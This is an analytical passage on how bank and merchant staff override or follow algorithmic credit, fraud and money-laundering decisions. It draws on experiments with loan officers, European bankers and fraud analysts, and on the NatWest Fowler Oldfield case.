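The monthly pattern could also come from closing delays, because the data record when a loan closed, not when the underwriter approved it. Suppose a lender approves 800 of 1,000 White applicants and 800 of 1,000 Black applicants, and refuses 50 from each group every week for four weeks. It closes 150 loans to White borrowers in the first week and 350 in the last. Delays push more of the Black borrowers' closings to the end of the month, so it closes 130 of their loans in the first week and 410 in the last. The approval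 rate would appear to be 75% for White applicants and 72% for Black applicants in the first week, then 87.5% and 89% in the last. The early gap would disappear by the end of the month even though the lender had treated both groups equally throughout.

Giacoletti and colleagues considered whether borrowers choose to close late. They found that Black borrowers did not respond more strongly to the interest they could save by doing so, and estimated that borrowers' preferences explain less than half of the change. But processing can also cause delays, and in their survey evidence, Black borrowers were 7 percentage points more likely to have a closing postponed.

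Their best evidence against a pure timing effect is that, in most of their tests on older loans, Black borrowers whose loans closed in the last week of the month performed relatively better afterwards. This suggests lenders had been turning away some sound Black applicants earlier in the month. Together, the mortgage studies make it likely that staff effort contributes to the gap, but they do not establish how much of the gap comes from biased overrides. Lending records cannot directly show a banker's preferences, which is one reason to run experiments such as the one with European bankers in the next section.

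### A car lender that tested full automation

Unlike the mortgage studies, an experiment in car lending allows a comparison between human decisions and what the system would have achieved alone. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large American finance company that buys loans from car dealers. Most of its borrowers have poor credit. When a customer wants a loan, the dealer sends the application to several lenders, which bid for it by offering an interest rate and a price.

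From 2013, the company randomly sent half of its applications to human underwriters and half to an algorithm that decided alone. According to Jansen and colleagues' 2021 slides, about 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The algorithm put the risk factors into a regression equation that the company had fitted to past loans.

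| Measure | Underwriters | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the amount invested | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 23.5% | 21.9% |

The algorithm's profit was 2.7 percentage points higher (10.2% in relative terms), and its default rate was 1.6 points lower (6.8%). Its interest rates were also about 0.44 points higher. Many loans were still running when the study ended, so the researchers forecast their remaining payments. But the profit advantage was still 2.5 points among loans old enough to have reached the end of their term.

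The underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results worsened while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. The researchers measured complexity by the error they would expect in a default forecast for that kind of loan. The algorithm's profit advantage was 4.1 points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. This is evidence against simply giving the hardest cases to people, at least when they work from guidelines without a model's help.

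The underwriters' incentives also contributed. They earned a monthly commission and usually bid against three to ten other lenders, according to *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the study. A low interest rate made a loan easier to win but reduced the company's profit.

The effect was clearest just below a limit set by the company. If a risky borrower wanted a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more. Underwriters' loans clustered just under this limit, and these loans often went to borrowers with past bankruptcies and had unusually low interest rates. In that range, borrowers approved by the algorithm were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than those approved by underwriters, and the algorithm's profit advantage rose to about 28%. Some of the algorithm's success therefore came from earning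 no commission, and the company might have achieved part of the same gain by changing how it paid its staff.

### Why replacing staff is a different test

The car-loan experiment compares people and the algorithm working separately, so it does not test what happens when people see the algorithm's recommendation and can override it. Staff who do worse than the algorithm when working alone may still improve on its decisions.

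In a hypothetical set of 1,000 applications, staff working without the model would decide 200 wrongly, and the model working without staff would decide 150 wrongly. These counts include 90 applications that both would get wrong. Staff and the model would therefore disagree on 170 applications, with staff right on 60 of them and the model right on 110.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Staff alone | 200 |
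| Model alone | 150 |
| Staff override the model whenever they disagree | 200 |
| Staff override 30 times and are right 22 times | 136 |

If staff override the model whenever they disagree with it, the lender gets the same decisions as without the model. A few well-chosen overrides produce better decisions than staff or the model alone, so the car-loan results can be compatible with Costello and colleagues' results for trade creditors. Letting staff make the final decision can also restore the incentives that automation removed. An underwriter on commission who sees the algorithm's interest rate may lower it to win the loan.

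To compare the options directly, the car lender would have needed a third randomly assigned group of applications, in which underwriters saw the algorithm's decision and could change it. It would also have needed to record each original recommendation, as mortgage lenders do.

Car lenders still differ widely in how far they automate. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei looks for an explanation in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the data behind automated decisions became less certain. Jansen and colleagues studied loans from before the pandemic, so their experiment does not show how the algorithm would have performed in such a shock, or whether underwriters would have known when to overrule it.

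## European bankers with an AI adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy which kinds of applicants they preferred, then had them choose between applicants. Half worked in retail banking and half in human resources. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants went against the AI's recommendations almost as often as they followed them, but that the AI still shifted their choices towards the groups its recommendations favoured.

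### Lending in a trust game

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. They told the applicants that a loan of 100 points from a banker would grow to 300 points, and asked how many of the 300 they would give back. Applicants could keep everything in this trust game, but on average they returned 108 points. For the personnel half of the experiment, the same people added up numbers for five minutes, and an employer earned more by hiring someone who got more sums right.

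The researchers used these results to train AI models to predict who would repay or perform well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an "interview score" based on applicants' answers about how they had found the arithmetic. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, 705 banking professionals each chose which applicant to lend to in 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade, from two minuses to two pluses, and a separate grade for each characteristic. Overriding the AI meant choosing the applicant with the lower overall grade.

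The researchers told participants whether their AI used gender and nationality, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants could ignore the AI. Each banker received what one of their chosen applicants had returned, at €4.30 per 100 points.

### What following the AI would have earned

Participants chose the applicant with the higher grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even when the grades were two levels apart, the largest gap in the experiment. The 55% combines bankers and personnel staff. Bankers said they relied on the AI less than personnel staff did, but how much participants said they relied on it had no clear relation to their choices.

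Gaudeul and colleagues give the bankers' results separately in points per loan.

| Banking professionals | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Returned by the applicants the AI preferred | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Bankers with an AI adviser earned no more than those without one, and about as much as if they had picked applicants at random. Always choosing the AI's preferred applicant would have earned them about 8 more points per loan with the fair AI and 10 more with the generic one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that full compliance would have been the best strategy for most participants.

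The AI's advantage is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers tested the models by cross-validation, repeatedly training a model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. The generic banking model was 92% accurate and the fair one 85%, while predicting a low repayment for everyone would have been about 70% accurate. It would be surprising if six broad facts predicted a stranger's generosity that well. The researchers did not hold back a separate group of applicants for a final test, and the bankers then chose among the same 528 people, so the AI was probably rating applicants whose repayments it had been trained on.

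The bankers' reluctance to follow the AI may therefore have been less of a mistake than it appears from the table. They also got no feedback on how their choices turned out, so they had no good way to learn whether to trust the AI.

The task also differed from real lending because everyone in the game had the money to repay, whereas a real borrower may default after losing a job. The stakes were low, since 10 points were worth only 43 cents. The experiment is better evidence of how bankers respond to advice on an unfamiliar task than of how well they judge credit.

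### How the AI's bias got through

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI partly to prevent discrimination, but oversight did not prevent it in this experiment. Without AI, participants chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. With the generic AI, choices also shifted towards men, and participants became less likely to choose Italians.

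How far the generic AI shifted choices towards men is less certain. The conference paper describes an overall reversal, from a bias against men to a bias against women. In the full report's detailed results, the bias against men shrank overall and reversed among male participants. These results also combine bankers and personnel staff. Bankers working without AI showed no clear preference by gender or nationality, so the initial preference for women came mainly from personnel staff.

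An AI can have this effect even though people reject 45% of its recommendations. Suppose lenders compare 1,000 pairs of equally creditworthy applicants, one man and one woman in each. Without the AI, the lenders would choose men and women equally often. A biased AI recommends the man in 800 of the pairs, and its recommendation raises an applicant's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55%.

| AI prefers | Pairs | Lenders choose the man | Lenders choose the woman |
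|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 800 | 440 | 360 |
| The woman | 200 | 90 | 110 |
| *Total* | *1,000* | *530* | *470* |

The lenders override the AI in 450 pairs of applicants, but men still get 60 more loans than women. The overrides don't remove the bias because lenders reject the AI's recommendations at the same rate whether it prefers the man or the woman. Another 30 overrides would give men and women the same number of loans if all 30 were in pairs where the AI preferred the man.

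The participants followed the fair AI and the discriminatory one equally often and rated them as equally fair, although the researchers had expected them to follow the fair one more. They could easily have corrected the bias by disregarding the grade for gender, which the screen showed on a separate line. But they were paid only for results, and the applicants preferred by the discriminatory AI returned more than those preferred by the fair one, so correcting the bias would probably have cost them money.

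The 13 professionals in follow-up interviews reasoned in a similar way, generally putting their employer's instructions ahead of their own doubts about fairness. One German participant said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

A manager who read the overrides in the example one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them, because the bias shows up only in the totals. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the Commission team behind the experiment, recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, writing clearer guidelines on when to override, and giving staff data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test any of these measures.

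### Participants' own preferences

Before making their choices, participants said which characteristics mattered to them. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and only 10% said the same of nationality. Participants tended to prefer applicants from their own country, whether Germany or Italy. Without AI, they were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. The fair AI did not change German participants' bias against Italians.

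Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants readily accepted the AI's advice when it matched their own biases, but their results do not quite show this. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of being chosen, the AI's recommendation adds 5 percentage points, and the lender's own preference adds another 5. The lender then follows the AI 60% of the time when they agree and 50% when they conflict. This looks like greater trust in advice the lender agrees with, but the AI adds 5 points in both cases. The experiment's results fit this simpler explanation, because participants' preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Users therefore keep their own biases even when the AI's bias is removed.

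The researchers also tested whether an unbiased AI could help a biased lender discriminate more precisely. Suppose a lender will choose a woman over a man only if she scores at least two points higher, and the true scores are 7 for the woman and 6 for the man. A lender who sees accurate AI grades will always pick the man, while one without them may misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and pick the woman. The researchers found no sign of this effect. But participants took so little notice of the grades that the AI could hardly have improved their judgment, so the danger may be greater where staff rely on a model more.

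The way the AI's grades were explained may have added to participants' distrust. The models took account of combinations of characteristics, but the screen showed a separate plus or minus for each one, which made it look as if the AI just added them up. In the interviews, professionals said they could judge how an applicant's characteristics fitted together and doubted that the AI could. An explanation like this can mislead staff about what their own judgment adds.

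### Predicting defaults at a savings bank

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks, using real loans and the bank's own staff. The bank was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans, and its bankers advised on which loans were worth funding. They were giving investment advice rather than making credit decisions, but they still had to judge whether the borrower would default, as a loan officer does.

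The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans, using seven facts such as the loan amount, the interest rate, and the borrower's income and occupation. For 73% of the loans kept out of the training data, it correctly predicted whether the borrower would default.

In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, drawn from a set of 24. They first gave a risk rating and a recommendation on their own. They then saw the AI's risk rating, on the bank's usual seven-level scale, and made a final recommendation. The researchers did not show whether the AI would recommend investing, so that the bankers would think about the rating instead of copying an answer. The researchers picked two of each banker's recommendations at random, one from each round, and paid €10 for each correct one.

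The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases, and their risk ratings differed from the AI's by nearly one level on average. Their recommendations and ratings both moved closer to the AI's after they saw its rating. The bankers never saw its recommendation, so the 30% measures disagreement rather than deliberate overrides.

The bankers' advice was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. Since a loan either defaults or does not, exactly one side was right each time they disagreed. In 100 recommendations with 30 disagreements, a 3-point deficit means the bankers were right in 13 or 14 of the disagreements, slightly less than half, and the AI in the other 16 or 17.

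Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. That fairly describes the average, but the reported figures imply a margin of error from about 8 points worse to 2 points better, which allows for a noticeable loss but little gain. The researchers also warn that the result depends on the loans they selected.

The American loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment did much worse, falling 12 points short of their model. Neither group had any information that its model lacked. The difference may have arisen because the savings bank's AI was less accurate, so departing from it did less harm. The bankers also saw risk ratings in a form they already used at work.

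### How customers responded to a banker's involvement

The researchers then approached customers visiting two of the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made an initial decision on each of the same ten loans, then received advice and decided again. The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive advice from the AI alone, from a banker working with the AI, or from a banker with no mention of the AI. The last two groups received the same recommendations, described differently.

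The researchers used the bankers' most common final recommendation for each loan so that every customer in a group received the same advice. These recommendations differed from the AI's on only two of the ten loans, and each set was right on seven. The bankers had therefore corrected one of the AI's mistakes and overruled one of its correct recommendations.

Customers followed advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier loans. They followed a banker working with AI no more closely than one who seemed to be working alone, which suggests that they did not expect the combination to be better. In a further online experiment, where everyone received identical advice, the researchers traced the effect mainly to emotional trust in the person giving it.

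Customers ended up with more money as a result, because the advice was usually right. If the effect comes from emotional trust, a banker's involvement could make customers just as willing to follow a bad model. A bank therefore cannot treat customers' confidence as evidence that its staff are catching the model's mistakes.

### What German credit staff say about departing from the system

In both experiments, bankers could disagree with the AI without justifying it to a manager or an auditor. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, looked at how staff use that freedom in German consumer lending. The study, led by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, drew on a discussion among 13 experts and interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The researchers did not count overrides or check repayments, so the study describes how insiders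 see the process but does not measure how well it works.

The lenders' systems combine the bank's own data with a credit bureau score, usually from Schufa, and display the result as a traffic light. A green light means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and a red light means refusal. A yellow light sends the application to a risk analyst, who can largely disregard the system's assessment. According to the interviewees, the systems apply fairly simple rules set by management and do not use machine learning.

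Some of the overrides staff described involved applicants whose circumstances did not fit the form. One adviser recalled a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. Another interviewee described an employee who processed an application manually so that parents on parental leave could get a home loan. These are low-side overrides, and the FDIC would call them informational because they were based on facts the system could not record.

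Other overrides were less well justified. An adviser complained that the credit department would turn down a sound customer because the bank had once had a default in the same line of business. A financial researcher said some lenders will refuse a loan that looks good on paper if an employee has a bad feeling about it, more often for property loans than consumer loans. The lender never finds out whether these applicants would have repaid, so experience may do little to correct such habits.

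Interviewees valued experience highly, and most considered human expertise superior to the system. Others considered the system more objective, which may make them less willing to overrule it. Züger and colleagues also found that staff often misunderstood the technology. Even people who worked closely with the system called it AI, and some greatly overestimated what it could do. An adviser who believes the system has detected a hidden pattern may hesitate to overrule a refusal caused by an empty income field.

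Züger and colleagues also argue that staff will be less willing to overrule the system if they fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision, and that it matters whether the bank welcomes internal criticism of the system. They expect bonuses and promotions to affect how much risk staff take, as pay did in the experiments on loan officers. They did not measure any of these effects in their own study.

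Front-desk advisers can also affect the result before the system makes a recommendation, because they help customers enter their details correctly. At the European bank studied by Berg, Puri and Rocholl, loan officers had a similar role and used it to get weak applications through. But honest applicants can lose out without an adviser. One banking expert pointed out that online forms have no free-text field, so the man with the severance payment would have had nowhere to explain it.

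The adviser who described that case thought an AI could not handle it. Today's language models can read a letter about a severance payment and work out whether the money will last until the pension starts, but a lender would first have to let applicants submit one.

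## Fraud analysts and money-laundering alerts

Fraud analysts can learn about their mistakes sooner than loan officers can, because the owner of a stolen card usually disputes a payment soon after seeing it on a statement. Researchers can therefore test analysts on old payments whose outcomes are known. Two linked experiments did this with professionals who reviewed payments for a large online merchant. The merchant's analysts do much the same work as a bank's card-fraud team.

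### The merchant's review band

In late 2019, the merchant's model gave each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000, and the score determined who made the decision, according to *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, a 2024 conference paper by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues.

| Risk score | What happened | Payments per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
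| Below 500 | Automatic approval | 821 |
| 500 to 617 | Review by an analyst | 147 |
| Above 617 | Automatic rejection | 32 |

The merchant's own rules also sent analysts some payments from outside the band. About 15% of the payments under review (roughly 22 of the 147) were fraudulent. The analyst saw the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's device and the card's history. They could approve the payment, reject it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who might contact the customer. The model gave these middling cases a score but no verdict, so the experiments tested how analysts used the score, not how often they overrode a recommendation.

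### Faster decisions and more mistakes

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran the first experiment with three analysts and 1,300 payments from the review band, selected so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first worked from the payment details alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with the score and an explanation of it. The explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away. Three common methods (LIME, TreeInterpreter and SHAP) produced these lists.

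| What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Share of frauds caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62% | 36% | 60 |
| Details and score | 51% | 25% | 45 |
| Details, score and LIME | 59% | 27% | 50 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 43 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 60% | 31% | 46 |

With the score, the analysts decided about 25% faster but were barely more accurate than random guessing. Jesus and colleagues suggest that scores so close to the decision threshold were too uncertain to be useful. Adding explanations recovered between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy, but this could be due to chance. The evidence that the score reduced accuracy is also fairly weak, because each of the first two conditions had only 200 payments.

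### Counting mistakes in money

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new payments. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, used 500 payments in each condition and let analysts escalate. They also added two kinds of dummy explanation. One listed facts picked at random from the model's inputs, and the other facts unrelated to fraud, such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

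They also changed how they judged the decisions. When only 15% of payments are fraudulent, someone who approves everything is right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition. The researchers therefore used "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. The weights come from a longer version of the paper, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. With those weights, the measure is

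(0.8 × legitimate payments blocked + 3 × frauds approved) ÷ (4 × all legitimate payments),

where each item is a total in dollars. The 4 reflects the sale itself plus future purchases, which the researchers valued at three times the payment. A wrong refusal costs less than that because many customers try again or come back later. The researchers assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases, which gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. A wrong approval costs three times the payment, because the merchant refunds the cardholder, loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.

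Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100, of which 17 are legitimate and three are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would be worth 17 × $400, or $6,800.

| Analyst's decisions | Correct decisions | Loss | Percent dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 17 of 20 | 3 × $300 = $900 | 13.2% |
| Block one-half of the visible risks: two frauds and two legitimate payments | 17 of 20 | $300 + 2 × $80 = $460 | 6.8% |
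| Block everything | 3 of 20 | 17 × $80 = $1,360 | 20.0% |

The first two analysts make three mistakes each, but the one who approves everything loses almost twice as much money. With these weights, an analyst should block any payment with more than about a 21% chance of being fraudulent. An analyst who aimed only to be right as often as possible would block only payments with more than a 50% chance.

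The weights are partly guesswork. For example, the researchers could not measure how often a blocked customer pays another way, so they assumed half the time. They tried other values and reached the same conclusions. A bank would need its own weights because, when it approves a fraudulent payment, it does not lose goods but may have to compensate the victim.

### No benefit from explanations

| What analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Share of frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
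|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 49% | 5.9% | 79 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 49% | 2.2% | 51 |
| With TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP | 9.7% | 38% | 3.2% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 41% | 2.8% | 66 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 39% | 2.6% | 58 |
| With random facts | 9.0% | 39% | 1.2% | 56 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 30% | 1.6% | 62 |

The score saved time, mostly by reducing escalations, with no detectable change in losses. The researchers added ten minutes for each escalated payment, so the fall in the escalation rate from 5.9% to 2.2% accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment. Analysts made their own decisions only slightly faster.

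Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped. Losses did not fall, and two of the three explanation methods slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds. The analysts nevertheless felt better informed, saying they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone and in 27% to 36% with a genuine explanation. They also recognised the dummy explanations as poor, but their decisions were about as good with these as with the genuine ones. A bank that surveyed its analysts about an explanation tool could therefore get favourable answers even if the tool did not improve their decisions.

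Because each condition contained only about 75 frauds, the study cannot rule out a modest benefit or harm. Even the apparent fall in the share caught, from 49% to about 40%, could be due to chance.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The share of fraud in the sample explains part of the disagreement. Analysts in the first experiment blocked fewer legitimate payments when they had explanations, and this matters more when most payments are legitimate. If 15% of the payments had been fraudulent and the analysts' error rates on fraudulent and legitimate payments had stayed the same, they would have been right on about 77% of payments with the details alone and 78% to 80% with explanations, which would have reversed the ranking.

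That arithmetic does not explain the score's effect. On the same basis, the score would still have lowered accuracy from 77% to 72% in the first experiment, whereas it raised accuracy from 77% to 82% in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial sample may have misled analysts who were used to seeing little fraud. The first experiment's results fit this, because analysts rejected only about a quarter of the payments although half were fraudulent. The smaller sample may also have produced a chance result, and the analysts had more practice by the second experiment.

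Both experiments used only three analysts, all the merchant had available, which is too few to represent the profession. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of the time saved with the score, though it cannot easily explain why they slowed down when explanations were added. They received no feedback on their decisions, whereas in their normal work they did, and they might have used it to learn when an explanation was worth reading.

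Explanations helped microlending evaluators who had plenty of information, but they did not help these fraud analysts, who also had detailed files. This limits what a bank can conclude from the microlending result. One possible reason for the difference is that the list of six facts repeated what was already on the analysts' screens. In the first experiment, the LIME explanations included the same fact for about 90% of the payments. In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts asked for more useful explanations, such as how the highlighted facts compared with past decisions. Current language models could write such explanations, but the experiments tested only the lists that were standard in 2019.

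### Why most money-laundering alerts are false

Criminals launder money by making the proceeds of crime look like legitimate income. To detect this, banks use software that raises an alert when a transaction breaks a rule or looks unusual for that kind of customer. An investigator then decides whether the bank should report the customer to the authorities, which in Britain means sending a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency (NCA).

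Even good detection software will mostly flag honest customers, because launderers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million customers launder money, and the software flags 80% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would produce 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so 93% of alerts would be false. If the bank halved the rate at which it flagged honest customers, 86% of alerts would still be false.

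The real share of false alerts is hard to establish because nobody complains when a bank misses laundered money, as a cardholder does about a stolen card. A bank can count the alerts its investigators close without a report, but that count includes any alerts about launderers they wrongly cleared.

This makes closing alerts hard to do well. In the example, an investigator who closed every alert unread would be right 93% of the time and would probably never hear about the 7% closed wrongly. The investigator would learn from experience that alerts mean little. A manager who measured only the number of alerts closed would rate that investigator highly.

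### NatWest and the gold dealer

NatWest closed many alerts about Fowler Oldfield, a Bradford gold dealer that police later suspected of large-scale money laundering. In October 2021 the bank pleaded guilty to three offences of failing to monitor the account properly. The Financial Conduct Authority, which brought the case, set out the events in its *Agreed Statement of Facts*, which NatWest accepted. In the sentencing remarks for *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc*, the judge, Cockerill (2021), described this as the first criminal conviction of a bank under the Money Laundering Regulations 2007.

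NatWest's unit for high-risk customers first turned down the dealer Fowler Oldfield in 2011. The relationship manager, the employee responsible for the account, applied again with more information and wrote that the bank would not handle any cash for the business. The expected turnover was about £15 million a year. Over the next five years, Fowler Oldfield deposited about £365 million, including £264 million in cash.

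For the first two years, the company mostly received electronic payments and withdrew cash to buy gold. In November 2013 it began doing the reverse, depositing cash and sending electronic payments to gold suppliers. Cash deposits grew from about £149,000 that month to £2.4 million in June 2014. They peaked at £1.8 million a day.

### What the monitoring system misread

The software recorded cash delivered directly to NatWest's cash centres as cheques, which it treated as less risky. The error affected over £165 million of Fowler Oldfield's deposits and eventually cost about £8,500 to fix. In October 2014, an investigator noticed cash recorded as cheques, and the same problem came up in another investigation a year later, but it seems nobody escalated either observation.

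Other gaps made this worse. For 15 months from June 2014, the bank had no rule aimed at cash deposits in the company's main account, which took in over £90 million in cash during that time. A general check for unusual behaviour was still running, but nobody had retuned it since 2008.

In December 2013, just after the cash deposits began, a bank-wide data exercise at NatWest changed Fowler Oldfield's risk rating from high to low. The bank could not say exactly why, but it had reclassified the company as a wholesaler of "metals and metal ores". Relationship managers could raise a customer's rating without approval but could not lower it. This rule guarded against managers who were too friendly with a customer, but it did not prevent the data exercise from lowering a rating.

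Despite these faults, the software raised ten alerts about Fowler Oldfield between March 2014 and the end of the relationship. The bank had enough warnings to act on, although a better model would have helped.

### What staff reported

Staff submitted another 11 internal reports between November 2012 and June 2016. Employees at the Washington cash centre in north-east England worried about the volume of cash, its musty smell and the number of Scottish banknotes from a company based in Bradford. They set up a team to monitor the deposits and made their own enquiries. At the Walsall branch, cash arrived in bin liners that split under the weight, and filled two floor-to-ceiling safes. A manager at the Basingstoke cash centre, days from retirement, called the deposits the most suspicious activity of his career.

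Other staff saw similar deposits and reported nothing. The Southall branch in London took in £42 million without submitting a report, and the Maidstone cash centre processed about £43 million without raising any concern. Some staff complained only about practical problems, such as full safes. If a bank relies on employees to notice what its software misses, results will vary widely between branches.

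### Why the account stayed open

Investigators usually closed the alerts because the relationship manager had an explanation. The table gives examples from the FCA's statement.

| Date | Warning | Main reason for closing it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Staff report: round sums and many Scottish notes | The manager said the cash was in line with the business |
| May 2014 | Automated alert: high cash deposits | The manager had already said there was no concern |
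| July and August 2014 | Two automated alerts: possible tax fraud and unusual foreign payments | An investigation of a separate staff report had yet to take place |
| June 2015 | Staff report: a large deposit entirely in £50 notes | The manager had explained the cash before |
| August 2015 | Staff report: £800,000 in cash over three days | The manager was satisfied, and the investigator thought cash was a small part of turnover |

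Investigators contacted the manager in only six of the 21 cases. In many of the others they relied on answers already on file, so they could close several alerts on the basis of one person's explanation. They closed two alerts in August 2014 because of a staff report, but the investigator who handled that report did not mention either alert. In the last case in the table, cash made up 82% of the company's turnover in the previous year.

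The manager's explanations sounded plausible. He said, for instance, that Scottish customers were buying gold before the 2014 independence referendum. An investigator was reassured by a newspaper article about such purchases, but the article could not show where Fowler Oldfield's cash had come from. The manager also said that tax officials had cleared the company, when they were investigating it for possible involvement in tax fraud. NatWest's internal inquiry found no evidence that he knew of any crime. NatWest dismissed him over other conduct on the account, including giving the company details of the bank's warning signs for credit problems.

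The bank's manager for Fowler Oldfield was nevertheless a poor person to rely on, because he had vouched for the company from the start and by 2014 it was the bank's most lucrative customer in the Bradford region. Loan officers at the Chinese lender studied by Chen and colleagues faced a similar difficulty, because the employees who brought in customers also supplied information about them.

Until February 2015, investigators could not open the records that showed a customer's risk rating and expected business, although they could have asked for them. They closed nine warnings without direct access to these records. Software errors also misled them. In December 2014, an investigator recorded £7.8 million in cheques since August, when the true figure was about £21,000, and so badly underestimated the cash deposited. Human review offers little protection when the reviewer relies on the same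 faulty data as the software. AI agents can now gather records from several systems, but they would have repeated this error unless they had checked the original deposit slips.

Some of the strongest evidence was never added to the case file. In July 2014 the National Crime Agency formally asked NatWest about Fowler Oldfield's Scottish banknotes, which it thought might be connected to the drug trade. In September a manager in the bank's financial intelligence unit wrote that the explanations caused her "grave concern" and that there was enough suspicion to make a report. The next investigator knew nothing of this and closed the case. NatWest filed no suspicious activity report on Fowler Oldfield itself until after it learned of the police investigation in June 2016.

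### When repeated alerts should count

Bank procedure required investigators to look only at what had happened since the last closed alert, so they treated each alert as if it were the first. In the earlier example, a launderer is 80 times as likely as an honest customer to trigger an alert, so one alert raises the chance of laundering from 0.1% to about 7%. A second, independent alert would raise it to about 87%.

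Alerts are rarely that independent. An honest gold dealer who handles a lot of cash might trigger the same rule every month, and the tenth alert would tell investigators almost nothing new. After the case came to light, NatWest reviewed over 300 other accounts on which investigators had repeatedly decided against a report, and found no further concerns. Judging customers by the number of alerts alone would therefore have put many of them under suspicion without good reason.

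The warnings about Fowler Oldfield deserved more weight because they came from different sources and described different things. No single harmless fact about the business would explain an alert about cash volume, a smell that suggested long storage, strangers paying in £50 notes and a question from the NCA. An investigator who saw them together would have needed a separate explanation for each.

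### Closing alerts on time

Most of the investigations took place at a new office in Borehamwood, near London, where many staff had never done such work. They had to close alerts within 30 days, and Cockerill found that many put meeting the deadline ahead of investigating thoroughly. A team manager who resigned in July 2014 complained of a drive for speed over quality. The bank's quality checks did not correct this. Checkers reviewed three of the Fowler Oldfield cases before the police investigation became known and did not disagree with any of the decisions.

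By November 2015 NatWest was receiving 9,000 alerts a month from its software. Investigators could handle only about 6,500 of them, because only 70 people could use the system at once. The bank responded by switching off rules whose alerts had led to few or no reports to the National Crime Agency.

This was a reasonable way to remove bad rules only if investigators had judged the alerts correctly. One of the removed rules looked for large cheque deposits. It had flagged Fowler Oldfield three times, probably because the software had mistaken the company's cash for cheques. Investigators had wrongly closed the alerts, which made the rule look useless. The bank switched it off in January 2016. Between then and September, when the accounts were frozen, Fowler Oldfield paid in over £131 million through the cash centres.

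Cockerill adds that closing an alert made later ones less likely, because the algorithm learned from experience. Any model that learns from its reviewers' decisions can learn their mistakes in the same way. A bank can reduce this risk by having experienced investigators re-examine a random sample of closed alerts before it uses them to retrain a model or retire a rule.

NatWest's *National Westminster Bank Plc pleads guilty to breaches of regulations* (2021) attributes the offences to "operational weaknesses". An internal review in 2017 had concluded that investigators followed the process approved at the time. Both may be true, which is why the bank had to change the process. It now escalates repeated decisions not to report a customer and trains investigators to challenge relationship managers and reach their own conclusions.

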